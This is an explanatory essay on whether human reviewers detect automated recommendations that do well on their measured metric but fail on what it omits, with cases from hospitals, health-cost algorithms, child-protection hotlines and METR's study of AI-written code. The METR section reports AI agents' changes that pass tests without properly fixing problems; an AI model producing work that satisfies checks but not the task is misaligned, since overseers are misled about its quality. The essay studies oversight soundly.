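# Whether human reviewers catch automated recommendations that do well on their metric and fail on what it leaves out

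## How a recommendation can score well and still be wrong

In human review of automated recommendations, a computer system proposes a decision and a person, the reviewer, decides whether it takes effect. The reviewer overrides a recommendation by making a different decision. In the United States, pretrial officers see a risk assessment before they set bail, doctors work with clinical decision support software, and managers consult pre-employment assessments before they hire. *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2024) gives all three as cases where the human keeps the final say.

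Human review is appealing partly because someone is there to catch the cases the system gets wrong, but the general record is not encouraging. McLaughlin and Spiess cite two reviews of the evidence. Hemmer and colleagues surveyed 53 articles and found that a person working with an algorithm outperformed both the person alone and the algorithm alone in only 16. A 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone found that human–AI combinations did worse on average than the better of the two working separately. These figures pool many tasks and many kinds of mistake, though, and reviewers can see some kinds much more easily than others.

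### Two kinds of error

Every system that makes recommendations predicts or optimises some quantity, such as cost, bed-days or tests passed, which is called its measured metric. A score error occurs when the system gets that metric wrong.

The Epic Sepsis Model warns hospital staff that a patient may have sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of US hospitals deployed it before anyone had evaluated it independently. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, reports that a later external check on 38,455 hospitalisations found that the model predicted sepsis badly. It missed two-thirds of sepsis episodes, and about 88% of its alerts were false. Given one patient with sepsis and one without, it ranked the patient with sepsis higher 63% of the time, when chance would give 50%.

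An unmeasured failure is a recommendation that does well on the measured metric but is wrong because of something the system leaves out. For example, a hospital might use a tool that recommends early discharges to save bed-days (one bed in use for one day) but has no data on who has help at home. The tool recommends sending patient A home and correctly predicts that this will free three bed-days. But patient A lives alone, has no carer, and cannot yet manage the stairs.

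Somebody found the sepsis model's faults by comparing its predictions with what happened to the patients. Doctors on the ward had not spotted them, unsurprisingly, since a doctor sees alerts one at a time and cannot judge accuracy across a population. But the model was failing on its own metric, so anyone who added up the results could have found the faults. The same comparison would find no fault with the discharge tool. Its projected three bed-days matched the actual result, so the hospital's performance report would list patient A as a success.

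Reviewers can err by relying on a system too much or too little. Automation bias means following an automated output, or missing what it did not flag, despite available evidence against it. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) describes two forms. In an omission error, a person fails to notice a problem, or fails to act on it, because the system did not flag it. The standard example is pilots who rely on cockpit alerts instead of looking for trouble themselves. The same error occurs on a ward if the tool leaves a patient who is fit to go home off its list and nobody thinks of him. In a commission error, a person acts on a wrong recommendation and fails to take in contrary information from elsewhere, as when a nurse approves patient A's discharge with the words "lives alone" open on the screen.

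Algorithm aversion, the opposite of automation bias, is the tendency to ignore a tool's recommendations after seeing that it can err. De-Arteaga and colleagues review studies in which people knowingly gave up accuracy for some control over the output. Researchers have mostly studied automation bias in diagnostic tasks, where a person could in principle know the right answer, and algorithm aversion in forecasts of human behaviour, where even the best predictor will often be wrong. Findings about over-reliance or under-reliance in one type of task therefore may not apply to the other.

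The terms "automation bias" and "aversion" are easy to overuse. A nurse who approves patient A's discharge is not showing automation bias if she had no way of learning that the patient lives alone. If she knows there is no carer at home and keeps the patient in hospital for that reason, that is not aversion either. De-Arteaga and colleagues make a similar point about child-welfare screening. They argue that when a system's objective leaves out some of the costs and benefits of a decision, following the system is different from trusting it. A worker can believe the score is accurate for what it measures and still have good reason to decide against it.

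### A model of what the system leaves out

A little algebra makes the problem easier to see. Let M be the part of a decision's value that the system measures and U the part it does not. The true value is then

V = M + U

and the system ranks options by M alone. In the imaginary hospital, M is bed-days saved and U is the effect of the patient's situation at home, in the same units. Sending patient A home without a carer does harm worth 5 bed-days. Patient B's discharge would save only 2 bed-days, but B has help at home.

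| Patient | Bed-days saved (M) | Effect of situation at home (U) | True value (V) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | −5 | −2 |
| B | 2 | 0 | 2 |

The tool ranks A first, since 3 is more than 2. B should come first by true value, and A should not go home at all. If the hospital can arrange only one discharge that day, discharging A instead of B loses the equivalent of 4 bed-days.

One such pair might be bad luck, but choosing options for their high M can systematically select for bad U. This happens whenever options with higher M tend to have worse U, as is plausibly the case in a hospital. The patients whose early discharge frees the most bed-days are the ones who would otherwise stay longest, and people often stay long because nobody at home can look after them.

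How much damage does this do? Suppose that M and U follow a joint normal distribution, with means μ_M and μ_U, standard deviations σ_M and σ_U, and correlation ρ. Split U into a part that moves in proportion to M and a remainder e:

U = μ_U + b(M − μ_M) + e

Setting b equal to the covariance of M and U divided by the variance of M, which works out as ρσ_U/σ_M, leaves e uncorrelated with M. For jointly normal variables, uncorrelated means independent, so knowing M gives no information about e, and e averages zero at every level of M. The expected unmeasured value of an option whose measured value is m is therefore

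E[U | M = m] = μ_U + ρ(σ_U/σ_M)(m − μ_M)

If m and U each have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and their correlation is −0.5, then an option with a very good score of m = 2 has an expected U of −1. Its expected true value, m + U, is therefore 1, half its score.

The gap widens as the system searches more candidates. The best of 20 candidates drawn from this distribution has an average M of about 1.9, and the best of 100 about 2.5, while expected U falls from roughly −0.9 to −1.25. Selecting on M still helps here, because V rises by half a unit for each unit of M. It stops helping if the unmeasured part varies much more than the measured part. With σ_U three times σ_M and the same correlation, each extra unit of M lowers expected U by 1.5, so the options the system ranks highest are on average the worst available.

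An average can also hide individual recommendations that do harm. At m = 2 in the original example, U still varies around −1 with a standard deviation of about 0.87. If a total value (M + U) of zero is equivalent to leaving things as they are, roughly one recommendation in eight at that score does net harm. With no correlation between M and U, the figure is about one in 44. So a missing consideration can produce bad recommendations even when it does not skew the overall ranking, though it produces fewer of them, and the reviewer has to find them among many good ones.

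McLaughlin and Spiess model a more general version of the problem, in which an algorithm has data about a case, the decision-maker may hold private information, and the best decision depends on both. An algorithm acting alone can at best choose the action that is better on average for cases with the same data, so it will be wrong for some of them even if its goal is exactly right. A consideration can be missing from a system's inputs, from its metric, or from both, as the carer is in the discharge example.

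Their model also gives a reason to have a reviewer at all, since a person can add private information. In an online experiment with a made-up hiring task, participants did better with recommendations designed to complement their own judgement than with ones designed as if the algorithm would do the hiring. The best design was based on the assumption that people follow advice only where they are unsure. Participants using it did better than both unassisted participants and the best algorithm alone.

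### Cost as a proxy for illness

The best-known real case comes from American health care. Health systems run care-management programmes, which give patients with complex needs extra attention from nurses and extra primary care appointments. Places are scarce, so many systems use commercial algorithms to choose patients. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, examined one widely used algorithm with unusual access to its inputs, outputs and objective. Their main sample covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 White primary care patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015.

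The programme was for people with the greatest health needs, but the algorithm predicted each patient's medical costs. Cost was a proxy, a measurable stand-in for the goal people care about. It was a reasonable choice, since sicker people generally cost more to treat, insurers already hold the data, and much of the industry also used it.

The algorithm predicted cost well for both groups. Among patients in the top 5% of scores, Black patients went on to cost $35,541 on average and White patients $34,059. But at the 97th percentile of the score, the threshold for automatic identification for the programme, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8. The gap arose because Black patients cost about $1,801 a year less than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. To explain the lower costs, Obermeyer and colleagues point to barriers such as transport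 and competing demands from work or child care, and to reduced trust in the health system. An accurate forecast of cost was therefore bound to understate Black patients' needs, even though the algorithm did not use race as an input.

In the model's terms, M was expected spending and U was the need that never led to spending. The system mainly harmed the people it passed over. Obermeyer and colleagues simulated a fairer ranking by replacing healthier White patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients from below it, until Black and White patients at the threshold were equally ill. This raised the Black share of the automatically identified group from 17.7% to 46.5%.

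They then trained new models on the hospital's own data, changing only what the models predicted. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the model predicted total cost, and 26.7% when it predicted active chronic conditions. A buyer who judged the two models on cost would have picked the wrong one, because the cost model's highest-risk group accounted for 16.5% of all spending and the chronic-conditions model's for 12.1%. A 2026 paper, *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research*, argues that the cost-based algorithm would have passed a conventional validity check for this reason.

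Primary care doctors were the human reviewers in this process. When a patient scored above the 55th percentile, the doctor received background from health records and insurance claims and a prompt to consider enrolment. If doctors were catching the failure, the patients who enrolled should have differed from a random draw of patients with the same scores.

The doctors barely corrected the bias. Black patients were 19.2% of those enrolled. A random draw at the same scores would have given 18.3%, and a difference that small could easily be chance (P = 0.83). Choosing the patients with the most predicted chronic conditions at each score level would have given 26.9%. Enrolled patients also accounted for 3.3% of all active chronic conditions in the sample, compared with 3.4% for the random draw and 6.4% for the selection by predicted health. The paper says the doctors redressed "a small part"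 of the bias, which seems to overstate their effect.

This evidence covers the whole enrolment process and does not isolate doctors' judgement. Eligibility rules and other administrative factors that the researchers could not observe also shaped who got in. The racial make-up of a programme is an indirect measure of detection, because it does not show whether a particular doctor recognised that a particular score was too low.

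The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3,695,943 commercially insured patients and found that, at equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients. Working with the researchers, it tried a new target that combined predicted health with predicted cost, and the excess fell by 84%, to 7,758. New York's regulators called on Optum to stop using the algorithm or produce evidence against the study, according to a news report in the AI Incident Database.

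A later federal rule (Federal Register, 2024) addresses discrimination through "patient care decision support tools". The health organisations it covers must make reasonable efforts to identify tools whose inputs measure race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability, and to mitigate the risk of discrimination from each tool (Code of Federal Regulations, 2024). This duty would cover the cost algorithm, which used age and sex, but checking its inputs would not have revealed its fault, which lay in what it predicted. Organisations had until 1 May 2025 to comply. The American College of Radiology's *Scope of Practice and Prior Authorization Bills Take Center Stage* reported that by then a departmental reorganisation and changing priorities had made enforcement plans unclear. In *Four Imperatives for US Health Systems Governing Racial Bias*, Runquist (2026) writes that federal requirements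 on health AI are becoming narrower.

Researchers have kept returning to the case because Obermeyer and colleagues released synthetic patient data that imitate the originals. In *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024) give reasons to doubt that a more accurate system would have avoided the problem. They trained two models to predict cost, one with 150 predictors and one with 128 that left out past spending and demographics. At every programme size, the smaller model found more of the patients who went on to have at least three chronic diseases.

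Zanger-Tishler and colleagues also prove a general condition under which adding a variable to a model trained on a proxy worsens its predictions of the true outcome. This happens when the variable enters the predictions linearly and, given the other variables, correlates with the proxy in one direction and with the true outcome in the other. If the proxy differs from the truth only by independent random noise, extra information generally helps. So a model's accuracy on the metric is no guide to its accuracy on the goal unless somebody knows how the two are related.

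Closer auditing can reveal some errors that an overall average hides. In *Where Is a Prediction Model Miscalibrated, and for Whom?*, Modenesi, Chen and colleagues (2026) converted the cost-based score into a prediction of chronic conditions and checked it on the synthetic data. Overall, it looked very accurate, with 1.35 conditions predicted and 1.36 observed. But it predicted 0.78 too few conditions for a third of the patients, a group with hypertension and long medical histories, and too many for healthier patients. In a separate grouping, it predicted 4.3 conditions for the sickest 3%, compared with 7.7 observed. A model trained on health instead of cost had no detectable error in any group.

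This audit, however, needed a record of illness to compare with the score. Modenesi and colleagues acknowledge that an audit against a recorded outcome cannot reveal bias in that outcome, and that theirs worked only because a better outcome measure was available. AEquity, a method described in *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (2025), compares possible targets using as few as 1,024 patients, but someone still has to propose the alternatives and have data on them. The imaginary hospital keeps no data on carers in a form its tool or auditors can use, so its only protection is the person reading the recommendation.

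### What the reviewer has to do

To stop patient A's discharge, that person must get through four steps:

1. Have the missing information. Somebody must have asked A about help at home, and the answer must reach the reviewer.
2. Notice that it matters. "Lives alone" may be one line in a long record, and nothing in the recommendation draws attention to it.
3. Judge the recommendation wrong. The reviewer has to weigh the missing carer against three bed-days that the hospital really does need.
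4. Override it, which may mean extra paperwork or an argument with a bed manager.

Suppose the chances of success are 0.8, 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9. These figures are made up, and each one applies only to cases that have passed the steps before it, so the 0.5 is the chance of noticing among reviewers who already have the information. That condition is what makes it legitimate to multiply them:

0.8 × 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.288, or about 0.29

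Out of 100 patients like A, the information reaches the reviewer for 80. The reviewer notices that it matters for 40, judges the recommendation wrong for 32, and keeps about 29 in hospital. The other 71 go home to an empty house. The review misses most of the failures it is meant to catch, even though three of its four steps work at least 80% of the time.

Catching a score error takes different knowledge from catching an unmeasured failure. If the discharge tool had predicted that discharging A early would free 30 bed-days, an experienced nurse could see that the number was absurd without knowing anything about A's home. In an unmeasured failure, the number is right, so checking it doesn't reveal the problem. De-Arteaga and colleagues report that hotline workers were less likely to follow miscalculated risk scores. This is good news about score errors, but it doesn't show how often reviewers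 catch cases like A's.

The chain also helps in deciding what to fix. If every reviewer who judged a recommendation wrong went on to override it, the total would rise only from 0.29 to 0.32, whereas raising the chance of noticing from 0.5 to 0.9 would bring it to 0.52. Four equally reliable steps would each have to work about 95% of the time to stop 80% of failures. With the first step at 0.8, improving the reviewer's attention, judgement or willingness to override cannot take the total above 0.8, because for one patient in five the reviewer never learns about the missing carer.

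## When reviewers catch what the system does not see

Some reviewers do complete all four steps. Much of the field evidence comes from child protection, where workers take reports of possible child abuse or neglect and must decide, often within minutes, whether to send an investigator. Several American agencies show workers a risk score during this decision. The scores are based on administrative records, and the workers usually know things about the case that the scores leave out.

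### Wrong scores at a child-abuse hotline

Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, gave its hotline workers a tool of this kind in August 2016. For every child mentioned in a call, it estimated the risk that the county would place the child outside the home and the risk that somebody would report the child again. The worker saw only the highest of these estimates, as a score from 1 to 20. If any child's placement score reached 18, the tool also labelled the case a mandatory investigation, but a worker could still close it with a supervisor's approval.

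A software glitch then produced wrong scores. Some database queries returned zero instead of the actual count, so a family's history could be left out of the calculation. Most of the scores shown were still right or nearly right, and the workers did not know about the glitch. De-Arteaga and colleagues later compared the scores that workers had seen with recalculated ones.

The workers did not follow the number blindly, since they treated cases with the same displayed score differently. Where the displayed score was between 11 and 15, they sent almost 60% of the underestimated cases for investigation and about 30% of the others. The extra investigations seem to have been worthwhile, because in that range the county went on to offer services to more than half of the underestimated families it investigated, but to only 15% of the rest.

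Workers did less well with scores that were too high. They investigated overestimated cases less often than correctly scored ones only in the highest range. They declined to investigate 43% of the cases wrongly labeled mandatory, but they also declined to investigate 34% of all cases with that label, so much of their overriding had nothing to do with the glitch.

In a 2022 follow-up, De-Arteaga and colleagues counted only 41 wrongly labelled cases among 10,946 referrals, so few that that nine-point difference could easily be chance. They also found a hint of automation bias. Compared with similar unlabelled cases, wrongly labelled ones seemed more likely to lead to an investigation, and those investigations seemed less likely to lead to services, but neither result met their threshold for statistical significance. The two analyses are compatible, since a wrong label may make workers more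 likely to investigate, but by less than a correct label does.

Judges in Maryland showed the opposite weakness in a 2012 study by Bushway and colleagues, which De-Arteaga and colleagues describe. The study examined sentencing recommendations that contained human errors. Judges tended to discount recommendations that were mistakenly harsh, but in cases of violent crime they went along with ones that were mistakenly lenient. Perhaps reviewers look hardest for the error they most fear making. A hotline worker, for example, may worry more about leaving a child in danger than about making an unnecessary visit.

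The glitch also did not affect families at random. It mattered most for those with a record, because a false zero does no damage where the correct value is zero. Calls about these families may also have sounded more worrying for other reasons. The difference between 60% and 30% therefore mixes the workers' response to the error with real differences between the cases.

All of these were score errors, and the workers could open the database that held the correct records. The study is good evidence that people who have the original information do not simply obey a number, but much weaker evidence that they would notice something the records never contained. The workers also did not have to notice the glitch to depart from the score. A worker who heard an alarming call and read about a long family history would probably have asked for an investigation whatever the score was, and in the data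 her decision would look like a correction.

### An algorithm without the allegation

A trial in Colorado comes closer to testing whether reviewers catch failures the algorithm does not measure, because the algorithm had no data on the allegation itself. In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2025) randomly gave child-protection teams access to a risk score for some families and not for others. The trial ran for 17 months and covered 4,681 children.

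The score again ran from 1 to 20. It predicted whether the agency would remove a child from home within two years, based mainly on the family's past contact with child protection. A child with no history could therefore get a low score even if somebody had just made a clear allegation of sexual abuse, which state law requires the agency to investigate. A team of about five people heard the full allegation read aloud, looked up the score if they had access to it, and talked until they agreed on what to do. The tool made no explicit recommendation, but a high score was an obvious reason to investigate.

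Children whose teams had access to the score later had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries, or about 13 per 100 children instead of 17, according to the February 2026 version of the paper. Grimon and Mills had put the reduction at 29% in January 2025. The newer estimate falls just short of the usual standard of statistical significance (P = 0.068). A combined index of six kinds of hospital visit associated with maltreatment was 0.05 standard deviations lower for these children, which just meets that standard (P = 0.046). Access to the score probably helped, but the size of the benefit is uncertain.

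The teams achieved this without following the score mechanically. They investigated about 30% of cases whether or not they could see the score, and they investigated high-scoring children no more often when they could see it. An earlier draft reported a slight shift away from high-scoring children, but Grimon and Mills dropped that finding after tracing it to 544 children whose cases went to overflow meetings, where nobody consulted the tool.

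Access changed which children the teams chose to investigate. The children they decided not to investigate had fewer worrying hospital visits afterwards, a difference of 0.06 standard deviations on the combined index. Investigators also found injuries on about 11% of the children they visited, compared with 6% in the control group. Investigators did not normally see the score, so they were probably visiting different children and not just looking harder.

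The teams' notes give some indication of how a score that ignores the allegation could help people respond to it. With access to the score, teams more often mentioned custody and other children in the household, and more often used words such as "new", "prior" and "immediate". Both increases were about four percentage points. Grimon and Mills suggest that the score saved workers the effort of piecing together a family's history, which left them more time to consider what had changed. This is plausible, and it fits the finding that the benefits were concentrated in complicated cases. But word counts from meeting notes are weak evidence of what people were thinking.

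Better outcomes alone do not show that people corrected an algorithm. *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector*, a randomised evaluation of 4,752 referrals in Northampton County by Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, also found benefits from showing a score. But the supervisors there seem to have done better by acting on the score, since those who saw it increased foster-care placements and services for the children at highest predicted risk, and later reports of maltreatment fell.

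### What the algorithm would have done alone

The ideal test of whether the Colorado teams improved on their algorithm would add a group of families for whom the algorithm made every decision. The law ruled this out, so Grimon and Mills estimated the result. They took the control group, whose teams had decided without a score, and ranked the children by predicted risk. They then assumed the algorithm would investigate the top 30%, the same share the teams investigated. Each child falls into one of four groups, depending on whether the team investigated and whether the algorithm would have.

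| Team's decision | Algorithm's decision | Harm assumed under the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Investigate | Investigate | Same as observed |
| Do not investigate | Do not investigate | Same as observed |
| Investigate | Do not investigate | Same as observed, as if the investigation had made no difference |
| Do not investigate | Investigate | Observed harm minus an assumed benefit of investigating |

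Nobody knows how much an investigation helps the average child, so Grimon and Mills tried a range of values. For example, if a child's harm index was 0.8 and the assumed benefit was 0.5, the child's index under the algorithm would be 0.3. They did not let any child's index fall below that of a child with no relevant hospital visits.

The assumption about investigations that the algorithm would drop favors the algorithm. A team might have investigated a child because of a frightening report, and the visit might have protected that child, but the calculation does not count that benefit. It is therefore meant to show the best that the algorithm could have done.

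Teams with access to the score did slightly better than this best case when the assumed benefit was below one standard deviation, and about as well when it was larger. One standard deviation would be a huge effect, about twice the difference in harm between children who went into foster care and children who did not.

Even so, the estimate does not prove that the teams beat the algorithm, because the difference was small enough to be due to chance. It is still some evidence that they did, since a more realistic estimate would probably make the algorithm look worse. But that reasoning assumes that investigations do no harm, and Grimon and Mills acknowledge that they can be intrusive and traumatic. If the investigations that the algorithm would have dropped made children's health worse on average, the supposed best case would understate how well the algorithm could do.

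They also assume that an investigation helps every child equally, and they test only one simple rule, which is to investigate the children most likely to enter foster care. An algorithm built to predict who would benefit from a visit might do better. Grimon and Mills calculate that perfectly predicting which children would come to harm could work better than the teams' decisions if investigations were very effective. So the estimate is a reason to doubt that this algorithm should decide alone, but it is weak evidence about a better one.

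A simpler comparison is more informative about overrides. A score of 20 meant a 48% chance of removal within two years, yet teams still decided not to investigate some of the children who received it. Those children later suffered harm almost 0.6 standard deviations above average when teams could not see the score, but only about 0.1 above average when they could (P = 0.07 for the difference). Teams were better at choosing which high-scoring children did not need a visit when they could see the score. This result is also imprecise, but it requires no guess about what would have happened under an algorithm.

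### Detection or disregard?

A reviewer who ignores a system and decides for herself will still depart from many of its wrong recommendations. Suppose a team decides correctly 70% of the time without any tool, and its mistakes are unrelated to the tool's. If the team ignores the tool, it will override 70% of the wrong recommendations, but also 30% of the sound ones. The 70% figure alone would therefore make the team seem better at catching the tool's errors than it is.

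Transcripts from another Colorado county show how reviewers can ignore a score. In *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) analysed recordings of team meetings in Douglas County soon after the agency introduced a similar tool. The recordings cover 207 referrals, and only some teams, chosen at random, had access to the score. Those teams reviewed the family's history and the new report, discussed the case and reached an initial decision before they opened the score.

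When the score matched the team's view, people took it as confirmation and moved on. They found scores in the middle of the range useless because they had to decide yes or no. When a score differed from the team's view, people usually explained why the score must be wrong. One worker said, "For the most part it doesn't change what I think." Eiermann and colleagues found only two cases in which a high score changed the decision. One involved possible physical abuse and a score of 16, and the other an allegation of sexual abuse and a score of 20. Across the referrals, scores had no detectable association with decisions to investigate (P = 0.72).

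Some of the teams' explanations pointed to context that the score lacked. In one case, workers thought that old allegations against a biological parent had inflated the score, although the child no longer stayed overnight with that parent and was living part-time with a step-parent. Workers justified four decisions not to investigate by noting that the family already had a social worker or that the parents had already been referred to a substance-abuse counsellor. In another case, they set aside a score of 19 because the agency had already investigated the concerns behind it. If the workers described the facts correctly, these are good reasons, and the kind that human review is supposed to supply.

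Other explanations were guesswork. Workers expected parents' criminal records to raise scores, but this tool did not use those records. They speculated that it gave great weight to alcohol, without knowing how the model worked. Some admitted that they had not read the training materials.

On balance, the teams in the transcripts seem to have been disregarding the score more than detecting its failures. They decided first and then judged the score by whether it agreed with them. A team trying to detect failures would sometimes question a score that supported its decision. For example, a low score for a child with no history may only mean that the tool had little data. Eiermann and colleagues observed no case in which anyone challenged a score that matched the team's view.

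Ignoring the score may do no harm if the team's own judgement is better. Nobody can tell whether it was better here, because Eiermann and colleagues studied the discussions and not what later happened to the children. The recordings also come from one county when the tool was new, and the workers knew that researchers would be watching. But if teams do ignore the score, the review catches only the cases they would have got right without the score, and the county gains little from the tool.

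Researchers need to know what similar reviewers would decide without a recommendation to tell whether reviewers noticed a bad recommendation or simply ignored it. The trial by Grimon and Mills includes that comparison, and teams made different choices when they could see the score. Allegheny County's workers did not ignore their tool either. De-Arteaga and colleagues report that, among cases whose correct score called for the mandatory label, the share that workers sent for investigation rose from 58% to 71% after the tool was introduced.

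### Code that passes its tests

Software development offers a clearer example of unmeasured failures because the metric is whether code passes a set of tests. SWE-bench Verified is a collection of 500 real problems from open-source projects. An AI system tries to fix each problem by changing the project's code, and an automated grader accepts the change if it passes the tests.

In March 2026 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, published a study of how human reviewers would judge such changes. It recruited four maintainers, the people who decide which changes a project accepts, from three of the projects. They reviewed 296 AI-written changes. The main results concern changes that had passed the tests. METR told the maintainers that these changes had passed, but not whether a person or an AI system had written any change.

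The maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written changes that passed, even after METR corrected for inconsistency in their decisions. The correction used 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted. In the study, the maintainers accepted only 68% of them. Standards change and some judgements about code are subjective, so a rejection does not prove that a change is bad.

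METR therefore divided the maintainers' acceptance rate by 0.68. If they accepted 34% of a model's changes, the corrected rate would be 34/68, or 50%. Before the correction, the share of changes that passed the tests was about 35 percentage points higher than the share that maintainers would accept, averaged over five models. After the correction, the average gap was about 24 points.

This correction is reasonable but rough. It is exact only if maintainers accept a good change 68% of the time, whoever wrote it, and never accept a bad one. The 68% comes from only 47 changes, so the true rate could plausibly be between about 55% and 81%, which would put the corrected figure in the example between 42% and 62%. METR's published margins of error don't include this uncertainty. The maintainers may also have recognised some of the human-written changes, since these were already part of their projects.

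Some of the rejected changes worked but were badly written or ignored the project's conventions. Others fixed the reported problem but broke something else. In the most serious cases, the change passed the tests without properly fixing the problem. A project that merged code based only on test results would have accepted all of these changes.

Claude 4 Opus did better on the tests than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but the share of changes that maintainers would accept hardly rose. The main difference was that many more changes, instead of failing the tests, passed them and fell short only on code quality, which only a person would catch. METR cautions that better prompting might fix many of these problems, and that the models had a single attempt while human developers usually revise their work after feedback. The most recent model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, so newer systems may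 do better.

The maintainers worked under favourable conditions. They knew the projects well and could read every line of a change. METR paid them by the hour, with a bonus if their peers rated the reviews highly. They lacked the automated checks they would normally run, but a reviewer with a long queue and an impatient colleague could easily miss more than they did. We also cannot tell from the study what share of bad changes they caught, because their own verdicts were the only test of which changes were bad.

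### Overrides that make things worse

People sometimes override a system because they care about something it does not count. Van Donselaar and colleagues (2010), in *Ordering Behavior in Retail Stores and Implications for Automated Replenishment*, studied store managers who changed automated stock orders. According to De-Arteaga and colleagues' summary, managers could improve on the system by considering the cost of handling goods in stores and the extra sales from better-stocked shelves. The system's objective included neither. Yet De-Arteaga and colleagues also list this study among the evidence that overrides can reduce overall performance, so managers may have good reasons for only some of their changes.

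Plenty of other research suggests that overrides often do harm. Grimon and Mills describe a pattern of poor overrides and cite, among other work, a 2023 study of radiologists by Agarwal and colleagues. They also cite a 2022 study of bail judges by Angelova and colleagues, once as evidence of questionable overrides and once as evidence that experts can partly correct an algorithm's biases, and judges may well do both.

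*Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cheng and Chouldechova, 2022) describes a study by Albright (2019) of bail decisions in Kentucky, where the recommended default for moderate-risk defendants was release without a financial bond. Judges overrode this default more often for Black defendants than for similar white defendants. If race influenced those decisions, the judges were considering something the system was right to leave out. Discretion that allows reviewers to use knowledge the system lacks also allows them to act on prejudice.

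Much of this evidence is open to a serious objection. A researcher who scores overrides by the system's own metric will count some good decisions as mistakes. In the imaginary hospital, a nurse who keeps patient A and discharges patient B instead reduces the bed-days saved from 3 to 2. Her decision looks worse on that metric, even though it replaces a loss of 2 in true value with a gain of 2. The same can happen in bail decisions, where a tool might predict only whether a defendant will miss a court date, while the judge also considers that he is the sole carer for two children.

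The reply is much less persuasive for radiologists. They and their software mostly have the same task, determining whether the patient has a particular disease, so an override that lowers accuracy is usually just an error. The reply can also excuse too much, because if a reviewer can defend any override by appealing to a goal nobody measured, no evidence could ever count against her. She should be able to name the goal, and someone should be able to check whether the override served it.

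Grimon and Mills could make such a check because they had hospital records that neither the algorithm nor the teams had used. They also looked at fairness, which was not part of the algorithm's objective. They estimate that the algorithm alone would have investigated significantly more Hispanic and low-income children than teams without the tool did. The extra investigations did not appear to reduce harm to those children more than teams with the tool did. An evaluation based only on how well decisions matched predicted risk would have rated the teams lower for departing from the score.

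### What made correction possible

When people seem to have corrected a system, they had information from outside it. Allegheny County's workers had the call and the original records, the Colorado teams had the new allegation, and METR's maintainers had the code itself. But more information is not always enough. The primary care doctors in the health-cost case received background from their patients' health records along with the score, and enrolment still barely changed the racial balance.

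Reviewers also seem to do better when they know what the system leaves out. The Colorado teams had learned in training that their score summarised a family's history and left out the current report, and supervisors still described it correctly at the end of the trial. The agency had kept the algorithm's inputs narrow on purpose. Grimon and Mills think this reminded workers that their own judgement mattered. They point out that it fits the 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, which suggests that people and algorithms combine best when people have more expertise in a task and know where their advantage lies. If so, adding more data to an algorithm could improve its predictions but make its users lose track of what it still leaves out.

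When reviewers see the score may also matter. Workers in Allegheny County entered the details of the call before the score appeared, and the Colorado teams heard the allegation before they looked up theirs. Forming some view of the case first may protect people against the deference that laboratory studies often find. Douglas County went furthest by asking its teams for an initial decision before they saw the score, and they then hardly used it. An agency that wants both independent judgment and some benefit from its tool has to compromise between the two.

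Overriding was also fairly easy in most of these settings. Workers in the Colorado trial faced no professional penalty for not using the tool, and rejecting code is part of the maintainers' ordinary job. Allegheny County made overriding harder for cases with the mandatory label, because closing one required a supervisor's approval. De-Arteaga and colleagues found their hint of automation bias in those cases.

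They suspected that experience also mattered, because many hotline workers had learned to read the raw records before the tool existed. A new recruit who had always had a score might depend on it more. Cheng and Chouldechova examined this using the same glitch and more detailed controls. Workers who joined after the tool arrived did follow the scores more closely than senior colleagues, but Cheng and Chouldechova found no evidence that experience affected how well workers compensated for wrong scores. This is mildly reassuring, although it does not rule out a difference.

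No study here varied these conditions one at a time, so it is hard to say which mattered most. The reviewers also all had the advantage of getting the information the system lacked as a normal part of the job, in a phone call, a report read aloud or the lines of code on the screen. They did not have to suspect that something was missing and go looking for it.

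## Why a missing consideration is hard to notice

A reviewer can know a fact and still not think of it when it matters. Suppose the nurse reviewing patient A's discharge heard on the morning round that A lives alone. Her screen shows three bed-days saved, a normal temperature, steady blood results and a button to approve. All of this is correct and relevant, but none of it concerns A's home. To stop the discharge, she has to remember that A lives alone while reading about something else.

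Several lines of research suggest that people are bad at noticing when a consideration is missing. Few of the experiments involved automated recommendations, so not all of the findings apply on the ward.

### A car that will not start

Engineers use diagrams called fault trees to sort the ways a system could fail into branches. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978), in *Fault Trees*, tested how much people's judgements depend on which branches they see. Their full tree for a car that fails to start had six named branches: the battery, the starting system, the fuel system, the ignition system, the engine, and mischief such as vandalism. A seventh covered "all other problems".

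A group of 93 students saw this tree, and two smaller groups saw versions with three of the named branches missing. Each student imagined 100 trips delayed because a car would not start, and estimated how many of the delays each branch had caused. All the students read in the instructions that the named branches probably did not cover all the possibilities.

*Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) reports how students divided delays among the branches of a fault tree. Students who saw the full tree attributed 39.0% of delays to the starting system, the ignition system and mischief combined, and 7.8% to "all other problems". Students who saw a tree without those three branches should have put 46.8% under "all other problems", since it now included the missing causes, but they put only 14.0% there. The paper also reports results for professional mechanics, who averaged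 about 15 years' experience.

| Group | Missing branches | Share given to "all other problems" | Share expected from full-tree answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 93 students | None | 7.8% | – |
| 29 students | Starting, ignition, mischief | 14.0% | 46.8% |
| 26 students | Battery, fuel, engine | 22.7% | 61.1% |
| 13 mechanics | None | 6.0% | – |
| 16 mechanics | Starting, ignition, mischief | 21.5% | 44.1% |

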